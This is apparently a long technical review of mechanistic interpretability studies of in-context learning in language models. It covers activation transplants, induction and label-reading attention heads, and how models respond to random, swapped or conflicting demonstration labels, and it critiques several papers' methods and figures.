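To move a binding, Kim used two prompts, one pairing Tim with basketball and the other with tennis. This time Kim transplanted the whole hidden state at the last token from one prompt to the other, after layer 22 of the 24-layer model OPT-1.3B. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of trials.

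The two rates, 100% and 62%, measure different things, which weakens Kim's use of them as proof of two separable mechanisms. For the schema, any shift in the total probability of 50 food words seems to count as a success, while for the binding, "basketball" has to become the most likely next token. A small shift could pass the first test and fail the second. Showing that the mechanisms are separable would also require evidence that each can be moved without changing the other. It is hard to test whether moving a binding leaves the schema intact with this transplant, because the hidden state at layer 22 already includes the output of earlier feed-forward layers.

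Another comparison supports the schema result better. Outputs from another name-to-sport prompt produced 113.8% of the usual effect of demonstrations, averaged over eight models, while outputs from a prompt in a different category produced 0.9%. The late layers evidently write something that depends on the category and not on the particular names. It could simply be a higher score for every sport, which is closer to a list of possible answers than to a rule.

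The binding result is weak evidence about storage because layer 22 is so close to the end. By then the model has probably found "basketball" and only has to output it. The transplant still failed 38% of the time, which may be because the last layer could attend to "tennis" in the receiving prompt. Kim also found that the transplant succeeded less often when the model had already given the receiving prompt's own answer a high probability.

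Kim also examined 11 binding errors and found that eight of the wrong answers came from another demonstration. None matched the model's answer without demonstrations. Kim calls the eight cases recency bias, but the definition includes any other demonstration's answer, recent or not. The eight cases are consistent with a lookup that retrieved the wrong label, although 11 errors in one small model are too few to support a firm conclusion. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates for familiar answers, 83.3% in one place and 41.7% in another.

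All of these transplants are made at the last token, so they can't show where in the demonstrations the pairing is stored. The pattern also appears in Mamba-370M, a model without attention that carries its whole context forward in a fixed-size state. There, the transplant depended on the category far more in the late layers (78.4%) than in the middle ones (5.7%). Because Mamba can't access earlier label tokens directly, finding the kind of answer at the end of the prompt doesn't show whether a transformer got it from the label tokens.

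Transplants from somewhat earlier layers could test whether the last token's state holds only a pointer before the answer reaches it. This might be a pointer to the second label, for example, which a later attention head uses to find the answer. Moved to another prompt, the pointer would make the head retrieve whatever is at the second label there. In He and colleagues' experiments, some tokens similarly steered attention towards a name.

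Suppose the source prompt pairs Tim with basketball on its second line. The receiving prompt has Anna and golf on the second line, and Tim and tennis on the third. The model should output "basketball" if the transplanted state contains the answer, and "golf" if it contains a pointer to the second label. "Tennis" would suggest that the state contains neither, or that the model looked Tim up again. In Kim's example, Tim is on the same line in both prompts, so a pointer and a failed transplant would both give "tennis".

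### Transplants that cannot fail

If the keys and values at the labels in the foo/bar prompt are replaced, at every layer, with those from a copy of the prompt in which foo and bar are swapped, the answer must flip. The proof by Gao and Gao covers this transplant and others.

Let A and B be prompts of the same length that have identical tokens except at a set of positions $S$. For the foo/bar prompt and its twin with the labels exchanged, $S$ contains the four label tokens. Run the model on B, but at every layer replace the keys and values at the positions in $S$ with those from the run on A. The claim is that every position outside $S$ then has the same hidden state as in the run on A:

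$$h_t^{\ell}(\text{patched}) = h_t^{\ell}(\text{A}) \quad \text{for every } t \notin S \text{ and every layer } \ell$$

The proof is by induction over layers.

- **Before the first layer.** A position outside $S$ has the same token in both prompts, so it starts with the same vector.
- **From one layer to the next.** Suppose the claim holds at the input of a layer. A position $t$ outside $S$ computes its query vector from its own state, which agrees with A. It then attends to keys and values at two groups of positions. Those outside $S$ agree with A by assumption, and those inside $S$ agree because the experimenter has put them there. The attention weights and the attention output are therefore the same as in A. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, so its output is the same too, and the claim holds at the input of the next layer.

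The final arrow is outside $S$, so its last hidden state and the model's answer are the same as for A. This holds regardless of what the positions in $S$ contain. For example, if A and B differed only in one comma, the same transplant at the comma would reproduce A's output exactly.

When Gao and Gao exchanged the labels in this way at every layer, they recovered the whole change in the margin: −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, −5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. The proof means that this result only confirms that their software works, as they point out. The same would apply to any study that swaps labels, transplants the label positions at all layers and presents full recovery as evidence of storage.

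*Single-Position Intervention Fails* comes close to this case when it transplants all demonstration tokens. Because of causal masking, the demonstrations' states don't depend on the query, so we can take A to be the source demonstrations followed by the receiving prompt's query. If the two prompts line up token by token, $S$ then consists entirely of demonstration tokens. Replacing all of them before the first layer would be the same as replacing the demonstrations, so the outcome would be certain.

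The proof does not guarantee success in the actual experiment, because the researchers replaced the states at a single layer, after the query had taken in some information from the original demonstrations, and used averages over ten prompts. The averaging may also explain why the transplant from capitals to repetition worked only 5% of the time at layer 0 but 96% at layer 8. An average of ten unrelated words is a poor input for the early layers, while states at layer 8 may have more in common when their prompts share a task. Still, the 96% comes from replacing almost everything that could identify the task, so replacing only the output portions is a more demanding test.

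Zheng and colleagues' answer transplants are further from the case the proof covers. Their two prompts differ in both their strings and their answers, and they replaced only the answer states, one layer at a time. If those states had contained nothing about the strings, the model would have stayed at chance. The proof also doesn't cover task vectors, because they are inserted into a prompt with no demonstrations.

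A label exchange becomes informative again when the transplant covers only some of the layers. In SmolLM3-3B, the keys and values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.94 of the −5.55 nats (53%), a share that could have been zero. When Gao and Gao changed a sentence but kept its label, the two prompts had the same token at every label, so the proof does not guarantee the result of a transplant there, even one that covers every layer.

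## Tracing writing and reading head by head

Transplanting a label token's state can change the answer, but it doesn't reveal which attention heads stored the information there or which ones retrieved it. Induction heads are the obvious candidates for retrieval because they find a match earlier in the prompt and copy what followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads to learn a task from demonstrations, and compared them with function-vector heads, whose average outputs can make a model perform a task. The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

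### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt gave each head two scores and selected the top 2% of heads on each. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends like an induction head when a sequence of 50 random tokens occurs twice in a row. The function-vector score, which Todd and colleagues used, measures how much the head's average output helps in prompts with shuffled labels.

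The function-vector heads and induction heads had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

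To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, but left the top heads of the other kind intact. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

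Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By contrast, this improvement depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent contradiction with earlier work comes from measuring two different abilities.

This is good evidence that literal copying doesn't explain few-shot accuracy in larger models, but looser copying remains possible. The induction score is measured on random tokens, where a head can match only identical tokens. A head that matches related words, such as "rice" in the query and "bread" in a demonstration, could therefore have a low induction score. It could also have a low function-vector score, because averaging over queries would mostly cancel what it copies. However, Yin and Steinhardt say the query's answer isn't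 in the prompt, and where that is true, a head that only copies can't supply it.

The effect of removing induction heads depends heavily on how researchers define them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* scored heads by their attention to the labels in real prompts, without requiring a literal repeat of earlier tokens. Removing the top 3% of heads by this score greatly reduced accuracy, mainly because the model stopped giving valid labels.

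Yin and Steinhardt used training checkpoints of the Pythia models to follow individual heads. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models learn induction first and that it helps them develop a more effective mechanism. They also consider that these heads might perform both functions at once, but find this harder to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. A head that went from matching identical tokens to matching similar ones would show the same decline in induction score, and their scores can't detect that change.

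### Heads whose attention selects the label

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, looked for the heads that map texts to labels. Most of their experiments used Mistral-7B on film reviews, with unrelated words such as "far" and "boo" as labels. They applied principal component analysis to the hidden states and translated the leading directions into vocabulary words. One direction in layer 15 translated into words about sentiment, despite the unrelated labels. Adding more of its negative end raised the score of the label for negative reviews and lowered the other label's score.

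They then shifted the output of one head at a time along this direction. For about 5% of heads, this lowered the correct label's score by more than 1%, and most of these heads were in layers 18 and 19. These heads attended mainly to label tokens, especially those whose examples matched the query.

In the most informative test, Sun and colleagues swapped the attention that selected heads gave to the two labels. Doing this in 20 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 11%, while random swaps left it at about 99%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably choosing the opposite label most of the time. This shows that changing the attention to the labels changes the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues had shown only that this attention predicts the answer.

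It doesn't show why the heads attend more to one label. They could be responding to a class stored at the label token, or the final position could already favour "bar" and direct attention to it.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned 32 of these heads on 17 datasets with arbitrary labels. Average accuracy on four other tasks rose from 68.7% to 83.7%, compared with 75.7% when they trained 32 random heads. Choosing the right heads clearly helped, but training random heads produced nearly half as large a gain.

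### A prompt and its twins

Gao and Gao trace the route from the sentence to the label token and then to the answer. Their paper is a preprint, and no other group has replicated it. They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly on prompts with six or twelve demonstrations. The sentences came in two classes, such as animals and food, and the labels were invented pairs such as foo/bar or quil/zorp.

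They measure everything by the margin between the log-probabilities of the correct label and the other one. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. Qwen's average margin with twelve demonstrations was only 0.68 nats, a ratio of about two, so an effect of half a nat is large.

Most of the experiments copy activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. To remove a head, Gao and Gao replace its output with its average output. They compare each group of heads with random heads from the same layers and confirm every selected group on newly drawn prompts. These controls matter because a search through more than a thousand heads will find some that seem important by chance.

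Two kinds of twin prompt separate what a label token's keys contribute from what its values contribute. One swaps foo and bar throughout the prompt. The other changes a demonstration's sentence to the other class but keeps its label. The table gives the results for Qwen. The eight readers are the upper-layer heads that attend most selectively to matching labels.

| Change in Qwen3-4B's margin (nats) | Labels exchanged | One sentence changed |
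|---|---|---|
| Whole twin | −7.18 | −2.87 |
| Only the eight readers' values at the label tokens | −2.16 | +0.10 |
| Only the eight readers' keys at the label tokens | +0.56 | −0.55 |

The values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect of swapping the labels. Replacing both keys and values at every layer would not be a useful test, because it is guaranteed to reproduce the effect. Heads in Qwen share keys and values in small groups, and three of the 72 groups in these layers accounted for about half of the effect.

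The changed sentence matters more for storage because the label token stays the same. Replacing the keys and values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35 of the −2.87 nat change in the margin, or 82%. The paper's main text attributes this to the keys alone, but its table of effects lists keys and values together. The effects of keys and values are cleanly separated for the eight readers, whose keys account for only about a fifth of the total.

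A different sentence of the same class changed the margin by +0.08 nats, and the interval included zero. The label token may also store that the food was bread on a rack, but only the class measurably affected the answer.

The 82% also bears on the dispute over template tokens, since it came from label positions alone. But Gao and Gao don't report the same transplant at the arrows or line breaks, and the shares of different transplants can add up to more than 100%. In Llama, replacing the label tokens' keys and values in four successive quarters of the layers gave −0.02, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.04 nats, which add up to more than the whole twin's −0.23. The effect is largest in the middle quarters, which fits the proposed timing, since the class would not yet be written in the first quarter and would already be read by the last.

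Changing a sentence also had a much smaller effect in Llama (−0.23 nats) and SmolLM3 (−0.33 nats) than in Qwen. The numbers of prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the best evidence for stored keys comes from one model.

### Writing the class into the label token

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write to the label token. Each head attends from the label token to the words of the sentence before it and adds a vector that indicates the class. For a given pair of classes, this vector lies along the same line whichever label follows the sentence, so one direction is enough to store the key.

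This route differs from the one Cho and colleagues proposed, in which the colon before the label collects the text's meaning and passes it on. When they cut the connection between colon and label, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, which would make sense if the label could also collect the class directly. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both routes may exist.

The top twenty writing heads together account for 64 to 92% of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5%. Removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the group than for any particular head in it.

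Gao and Gao also added the class direction to the label tokens by hand. In SmolLM3, on tasks the model doesn't learn by itself, adding it at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats. Dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount made the single addition less effective and the divided addition more effective. They infer that later layers rework what earlier layers write, so a large addition at one layer can't replace the gradual process.

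The models stayed at chance when the classes depended on the parity or the third letter of a word, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. A linear probe couldn't read these properties at the arrow either. Adding the direction by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%.

Gao and Gao take this as a sign that the rest of the mechanism works once a key is present. But according to the appendix, they wrote the direction at the query and at the labels of demonstrations in the query's class, so they had already worked out which demonstrations matched. The experiment shows that the model can use such a match, but not that a missing key is the only obstacle.

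### Matching the query to the labels

The reading heads are in the upper layers and attend from the final arrow to labels whose stored class matches the query. Yu and Ananiadou had proposed this matching.

Gao and Gao describe a reader's attention with a formula that follows directly from the softmax. Let $N$ be the number of labels in the prompt and $n$ the number whose class matches the query. Set the score of a non-matching label to zero, so that its weight before normalisation is $e^0 = 1$. If a matching label has score $L$, its weight is $e^L$. All the other tokens, including the attention sink at the start of the prompt, have a combined weight of $C$. The share of attention on matching labels is then

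$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + C}.$$

Suppose 6 of 12 labels match and the match score is 2. The matching labels weigh about 7.4 each, or 44.3 together, and the other six weigh 6 in total. If $C$ is 20, the head puts 44.3/70.3 = 0.63 of its attention on the matching labels. If $C$ is 300, the share falls to 44.3/350.3 = 0.13. In both cases a matching label gets about 7.4 times as much attention as a non-matching one, but in the second the head copies much less from either.

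Because the formula is only algebra, the empirical question is whether each head's constants stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted $L$ and $C$ on twelve-demonstration prompts with two to six classes. The formula matched the measured share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. That margin is easy to meet for many of these heads, because any prediction from 0 to 0.15 would fall within it for a head that puts only 0.05 of its attention on matching labels.

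They then used the same constants on prompts with one demonstration per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had required a median error below 0.07, but the median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated the share for more than nine heads in ten. In the example with $C = 300$, going from 6 matches among 12 labels to 9 among 18 should raise the share from 0.13 to 0.18 under the formula. In real heads the share hardly changed. For example, one reader gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so adding more of them only divides that amount further. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why.

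The reading heads also need the class of the query. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of it. Changing the query to the other class moved the margin by −1.33 nats. Replacing only these two heads' outputs moved it by −0.53, compared with less than 0.05 for random pairs of heads. Their output points in a quite different direction from the class vector at the label tokens, but a reading head can still match the two because it applies a separate matrix to each state before comparing them.

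Gao and Gao tested whether the readers use this signal by replacing the two heads' outputs again while keeping the later attention heads' query vectors at their original values. Keeping these vectors fixed removed 93% of the effect. In SmolLM3 and Llama, many heads share the job.

### A signal that some label has repeated

Qwen often fails to retrieve a label when each label appears only once in the prompt. To find out why, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts with the same four sentences, where one prompt repeats labels (for example foo, bar, bar and foo) and the other uses four different ones. At layer 23, the states at the final arrow separate the two kinds of prompt along a single direction, with average values of +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't.

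The signal starts in layers 1 to 9, where sixteen heads attend from a label to earlier copies of the same label. Removing these heads lowered the value on prompts with repeated labels from +18.3 to −0.3, roughly halfway to the value for distinct labels. Removing random heads changed it by at most 0.7. Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half of the difference. In a later experiment on newly drawn prompts, removing the same sixteen heads lowered the value only to +13.

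The signal mainly affects how much attention goes to the sink. Without the signal, one of the sharpest readers puts 0.91 of its attention there. When Gao and Gao added the signal to prompts with distinct labels, the sink's score relative to the matching labels fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three readers. In the earlier example, if the sink makes up nearly all of $C$, a fall of 2.7 nats reduces $C$ from 300 to 20 and raises the share of attention on matching labels from 0.13 to 0.63. Gao and Gao describe this effect as a gate that opens the readers' access to the labels.

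The effect on the answer is less clear. Adding the signal at its natural strength raised Qwen's margin on prompts with distinct labels by 0.25 nats, but the interval included zero. At double strength, the gain was 0.78 nats. With the sixteen repeat-detecting heads removed, the margin ended 0.58 and 0.90 nats above the intact model's. Blocking the signal from the readers' query vectors removed only a quarter to a third of this effect. Either most of the effect bypasses those vectors, or the blocking was incomplete.

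Besides repetition, the prompts also differ in the number of possible answers, since some have four distinct labels and others have two. If foo and baz both follow sentences about food, either is a reasonable answer to a question about food, but Gao and Gao compare only foo with bar. The direction could partly represent the number of labels, or whether each class has a consistent label. Prompts in which labels repeat but contradict one another would help distinguish these possibilities.

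The value at the sink can also affect the model's predictions. In Qwen, which adds no special token at the start, the first position holds the prompt's first word. Setting that position's value to zero in the readers' layers lowered performance by 0.33 nats when the labels were distinct and made no measurable difference when they repeated. The same change at the second position had no effect in either case, which supports the idea that the readers fall back on the first position. Replacing the first position's value with one from another prompt lowered performance by 1.50 nats, so what the readers copy from there can matter a good deal.

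### Many readers, and heads that work against them

Gao and Gao count about ninety reading heads in Qwen. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02 nats. Removing any single reading head lowered it by at most 0.09 nats.

One reason for the large number is that no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The direct contributions come mostly from the last six layers, and the readers pass much of what they collect to later components. Gao and Gao reproduced 60% of the difference between a prompt and its class-flipped twin by moving only the twenty readers' outputs from the twin to the prompt. About a quarter of the readers' effect went through late attention heads, a larger part went through late feed-forward layers, and the rest went straight to the output.

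Limited strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because amplifying a few readers didn't fully make up for losing the others. With quil/zorp labels, removing seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The missing readers must have supplied information that the other three lacked. Another prediction, that removing the seven largest direct contributors would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, also found little support. The measured drop was 0.16 nats, with an interval from a drop of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24.

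Another 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Gao and Gao call them brakes and argue that the heads correct a bias towards recent labels. The readers' scores for the last label are 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than for the first, and without the brakes the model is biased towards the last label.

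Recency can't easily explain the size of the increase. If these heads only opposed the last label, they would help when that label is wrong and hurt when it is right. Removing them would then leave the average margin about the same if the two cases were equally common. So either the heads also suppress correct answers more generally, or the last label was correct in more than half of the prompts. It is correct in all three example prompts with repeated labels that the paper prints.

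Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because recency does more harm in those prompts. After 400 training steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after training on prompts with few demonstrations. In both cases the readers changed instead, and the harm from removing them rose about threefold.

### Keeping only the named heads

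Removing heads shows which ones matter. Keeping only the named heads tests whether they are enough. Gao and Gao replaced the output of every other head at the final position with its output on another prompt that used the same labels. Adding the changes they report to the intact margins gives these results for Qwen:

| Heads left working at the final position | Margin with foo/bar-type labels (nats) | Margin with quil/zorp-type labels (nats) |
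|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads keep 49% of the margin with one kind of label and 59% with the other. Part of the rest comes from hundreds of heads in the first twenty layers, each with a tiny effect. The larger set adds 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, which raises the margin to more than twice its normal size. Gao and Gao take this as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers where it operates, since the heads left out mostly work against the answer. But the larger set doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because it retrieves the label without some of what normally limits retrieval.

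The test leaves every earlier position intact, including the label tokens, so it doesn't check whether the named heads are enough to write the keys. Its result also depends on what replaces the missing heads. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set. An early version of the test took replacements from a neighbouring prompt, but that prompt had the same sentences with a different pair of labels. After Gao and Gao corrected this, the result for 79 heads and foo/bar-type labels fell from 0.49 nats above the intact margin to 0.28 below it.

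### What differs between the models

Twenty reader heads pass on the entire effect of a class flip in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama. Llama also has brake heads, although no single one stands out. Removing the top 24 together raised Llama's margin by 1.90 nats with twelve demonstrations, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Removing twenty reader heads lowered the margin by 0.56 nats on the same prompts but had no detectable effect with six demonstrations.

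Results for the start of the repeat signal are less consistent. In all three models, removing the repeat-detecting heads moves the signal in the expected direction. But in SmolLM3 the margin rises by 0.90 nats instead of falling, which Gao and Gao attribute to other information these heads carry. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which still answers with a label 67% of the time when given four distinct labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

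In Llama, too, an ordinary induction score is poor at identifying the heads that retrieve labels. The heads with the highest scores keep the model's middle-layer readers attending to the sink, and removing them raises the margin by about a nat. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy doesn't depend much on such heads. Gao and Gao still describe the readers as a kind of induction head, one that matches on the class of a sentence, which a test with random tokens can't detect.

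## What happens when the labels are random, swapped or missing

If a model answers by looking up stored pairs of text class and label, then the labels in the prompt should control its answer. Take a prompt of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", with a positive review as the query. A model that looks up pairs would react differently to changed labels than one that takes only the list of possible answers from the prompt and chooses between them by what the words mean:

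| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer from looking up pairs | Answer from the list and word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All swapped | "negative" | "positive" |
| Random | Either, about equally often | "positive" |
| Correct, but only "negative" appears | "negative" | "positive", if the model can supply the missing label itself |

With foo and bar there is no word meaning to use, so the second model could only guess.

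### Random and swapped labels

The older evidence seemed to favour the second model. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels in the demonstrations cost little accuracy. Newer models lose more. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* includes a similar test with eight demonstrations and six classification datasets. Random labels lowered average accuracy from 71.0% to 64.3% in Llama 3.2-1B and from 77.6% to 61.1% in Llama 3-8B. The fall was from 74.8% to 62.1% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 74.4% to 57.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. (The last pair averages the model's six datasets, because the paper's own average row for it contains another model's figures.)

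The averages combine tasks with very different results. On one set of film reviews, all six models in the study still scored 79 to 89% with random labels. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, they scored 61 to 80% with correct labels but only 51 to 55% with random ones, where guessing gives 50%. Without demonstrations, none of them classified any of these sentences correctly. So random labels do little harm where the model already connects the texts with the label words. Where it doesn't, they reduce accuracy to near chance, about as expected if the model looks up pairs of texts and labels in the demonstrations.

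Random labels are also a mild test, since about half of them are still correct when there are two classes. Swapping every label gives the prompt a consistent new rule that contradicts what the label words mean. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that only large models followed it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes models the size of GPT-3 as eventually able to adopt the swapped labels, and smaller models as unable to. It also cites later work in which smaller models struggled even with hundreds of examples.

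The limit varies by task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) changed labels in tasks such as detecting hate speech and found that all its models could learn the new labels to some extent, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the models were Mamba models, which can't go back to an earlier label token. So following swapped labels doesn't prove that a model stores pairs at those tokens, although the attention models gained most from extra demonstrations.

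### Why a wrong label does limited damage

Cho and colleagues attribute the tolerance of wrong labels to an effect they call label denoising, in which a correct label word strengthens the class signal at the label token and a wrong one weakens it.

To see how it could help a lookup, suppose again that a positive review contributes +1 along the class direction and a negative one −1, while the words "positive" and "negative" contribute +0.3 and −0.3. Let a positive query give each label token an attention score equal to the total:

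| Demonstration | Score | Weight before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review, "positive" | 1.3 | 3.67 |
| Positive review, "negative" | 0.7 | 2.01 |
| Negative review, "positive" | −0.7 | 0.50 |
| Negative review, "negative" | −1.3 | 0.27 |

If the labels are random, all four kinds are equally common, and the "positive" tokens get 4.17 of the total weight of 6.45, or 65%. The head still favours the right answer, even though the labels carry no information about the texts. Robustness to random labels therefore doesn't rule out a lookup.

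When the labels are swapped, only the two middle rows remain, and "negative" gets 80% of the weight, so the head follows the swap. It would keep to the usual meaning only if the label word contributed more than the text did. If label words and text classes overlap more in small models, as Cho and colleagues suggest, this account fits the observation that small models resist swapped labels. They infer that larger models have less overlap because they have more dimensions, but they didn't test this.

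The number of dimensions seems unlikely to be the whole reason. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.011 in 8,192, both close to zero. The word "positive" presumably overlaps with positive reviews because their meanings are related, and a larger space doesn't by itself remove that relation.

Random labels such as "foo" and "bar" should contribute nothing along the class direction, so the model's accuracy should fall to chance. But accuracy would also fall to chance if word meaning influenced the answer through a route that doesn't involve the label tokens.

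### Following the demonstrations or the words

Gao and Gao measured how much the meanings of label words influence the model by giving it each prompt twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with the two words swapped. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations, and the tasks were to classify text by topic, language, or sentiment, or to tell questions from statements. In both versions, the correct answer is the label that fits the demonstrations.

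Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning. Meaning helps with the natural labels and works against the correct answer with the swapped ones:

$$m_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{swapped}} = R - P$$

$R$ is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and $P$ is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B the margins are 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives $R = 5.75/2 \approx 2.87$ and $P = 5.05/2 \approx 2.52$. The table gives the averages for 96 pairs of prompts at each size. For the instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow users' requests, the margins are calculated from the reported $R$ and $P$.

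| Qwen3 model | Natural labels | Swapped labels | $R$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 14.05 | 0.55 | 7.30 | 6.75 |

Both parts grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of head at 0.6 billion parameters as at 8 billion, so they conclude that larger models follow swapped labels because the balance between existing parts changes. They present the rising margin as Wei and colleagues' result within a single family of models, but it reproduces only part of that result. Wei and colleagues' small models answered by word meaning, which would give a clearly negative margin, whereas the smallest Qwen model's average margin is near zero.

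The split can also be computed for any two margins, whatever produced them, because it only takes their half-sum and half-difference. In the denoising example, a single lookup gives a log-ratio of 2.6 with correct labels and 1.4 with swapped ones, so $R$ (the half-sum) is 2.0 and $P$ (the half-difference) is 0.6, even though there is no separate route for word meaning.

Gao and Gao argue that the model processes the labels' meaning outside their circuit, partly because removing most of the feed-forward layers reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. If these figures come from Qwen3-4B, whose margins before the removal were 5.40 and 1.62, the model lost about 70% of its margin in both cases. That looks more like general damage than a specific loss of word meaning.

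To find heads that suppress word meaning, Gao and Gao also removed one head at a time and measured whether $P$ rose. The summed effect of these heads was 1.73 nats at 0.6B, 2.06 at 1.7B, 3.61 at 4B and 4.03 at 8B. They single out this sum as the quantity that rises with the swapped-label margin. But the summed effect of the readers, the heads that retrieve labels, also rises at every size, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats, and four models are too few to tell which of the two matters. The search also covered 640 heads in each of the two larger models and 288 in each of the smaller ones, so there were more chances to find such heads in the larger models.

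Instruction tuning made $R$ and $P$ about two and a half times larger and left their ratio nearly unchanged. When Gao and Gao kept only the 189 heads they had identified in the base model, the tuned model retained 79% of $R$, so much of the old mechanism evidently survives. They also report that the tuned model suppresses word meaning more strongly, because removing the unnamed heads in layers 16 to 27 raised $P$ by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model. But this effect also grew by a factor of about two and a half, much as it would if tuning simply made all of the model's preferences more extreme.

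### One demonstration against the rest

Demonstrations still agree with one another when every label is swapped. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) instead changed one demonstration so that it contradicted the others. In one task, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from worked examples, and a prompt might contain several lines that fit addition and one that fits multiplication. In the other, it had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The four models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, performed at chance on both tasks without demonstrations, so they could not get the answer from word meaning.

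A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as many as 58. The harm persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted operation in 81% of cases in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. The chance baseline for these percentages depends on how many operations were possible. With only three, a wrong operation picked at random would match the corrupted one half the time.

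We should expect roughly this if each demonstration stores its own rule. In Hu and colleagues' addition task, the heads took a separate constant from each answer, and a wrong answer would supply a wrong constant. But if the heads weighted all eight demonstrations equally, the seven correct ones should usually outweigh the corrupted one. Accuracy also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, which suggests that the model gives some positions too much weight.

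To find the conflict inside the model, the researchers trained probes to recognise each rule. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate states, on prompts that asked for the name of the rule. With this method, both rules became visible only in the late layers. In the last layers, the correct rule had a probability of about 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero when all demonstrations agreed.

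Jiao and colleagues infer that the model first creates the conflict and then, in a second phase, fails to resolve it. It is uncertain whether the second phase happens as late as it appears to, because decoding a state with the output layer can miss information that a simple classifier detects in the same state, as it did in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

The study links each phase to a type of attention head. Vulnerability heads are mostly in early and middle layers. They score highly on the attention from the query's last token to a demonstration, multiplied by the relative change in the head's output when that demonstration is corrupted. Susceptible heads are mostly in late layers, and their support for the correct rule over the corrupted one falls most when the corruption appears.

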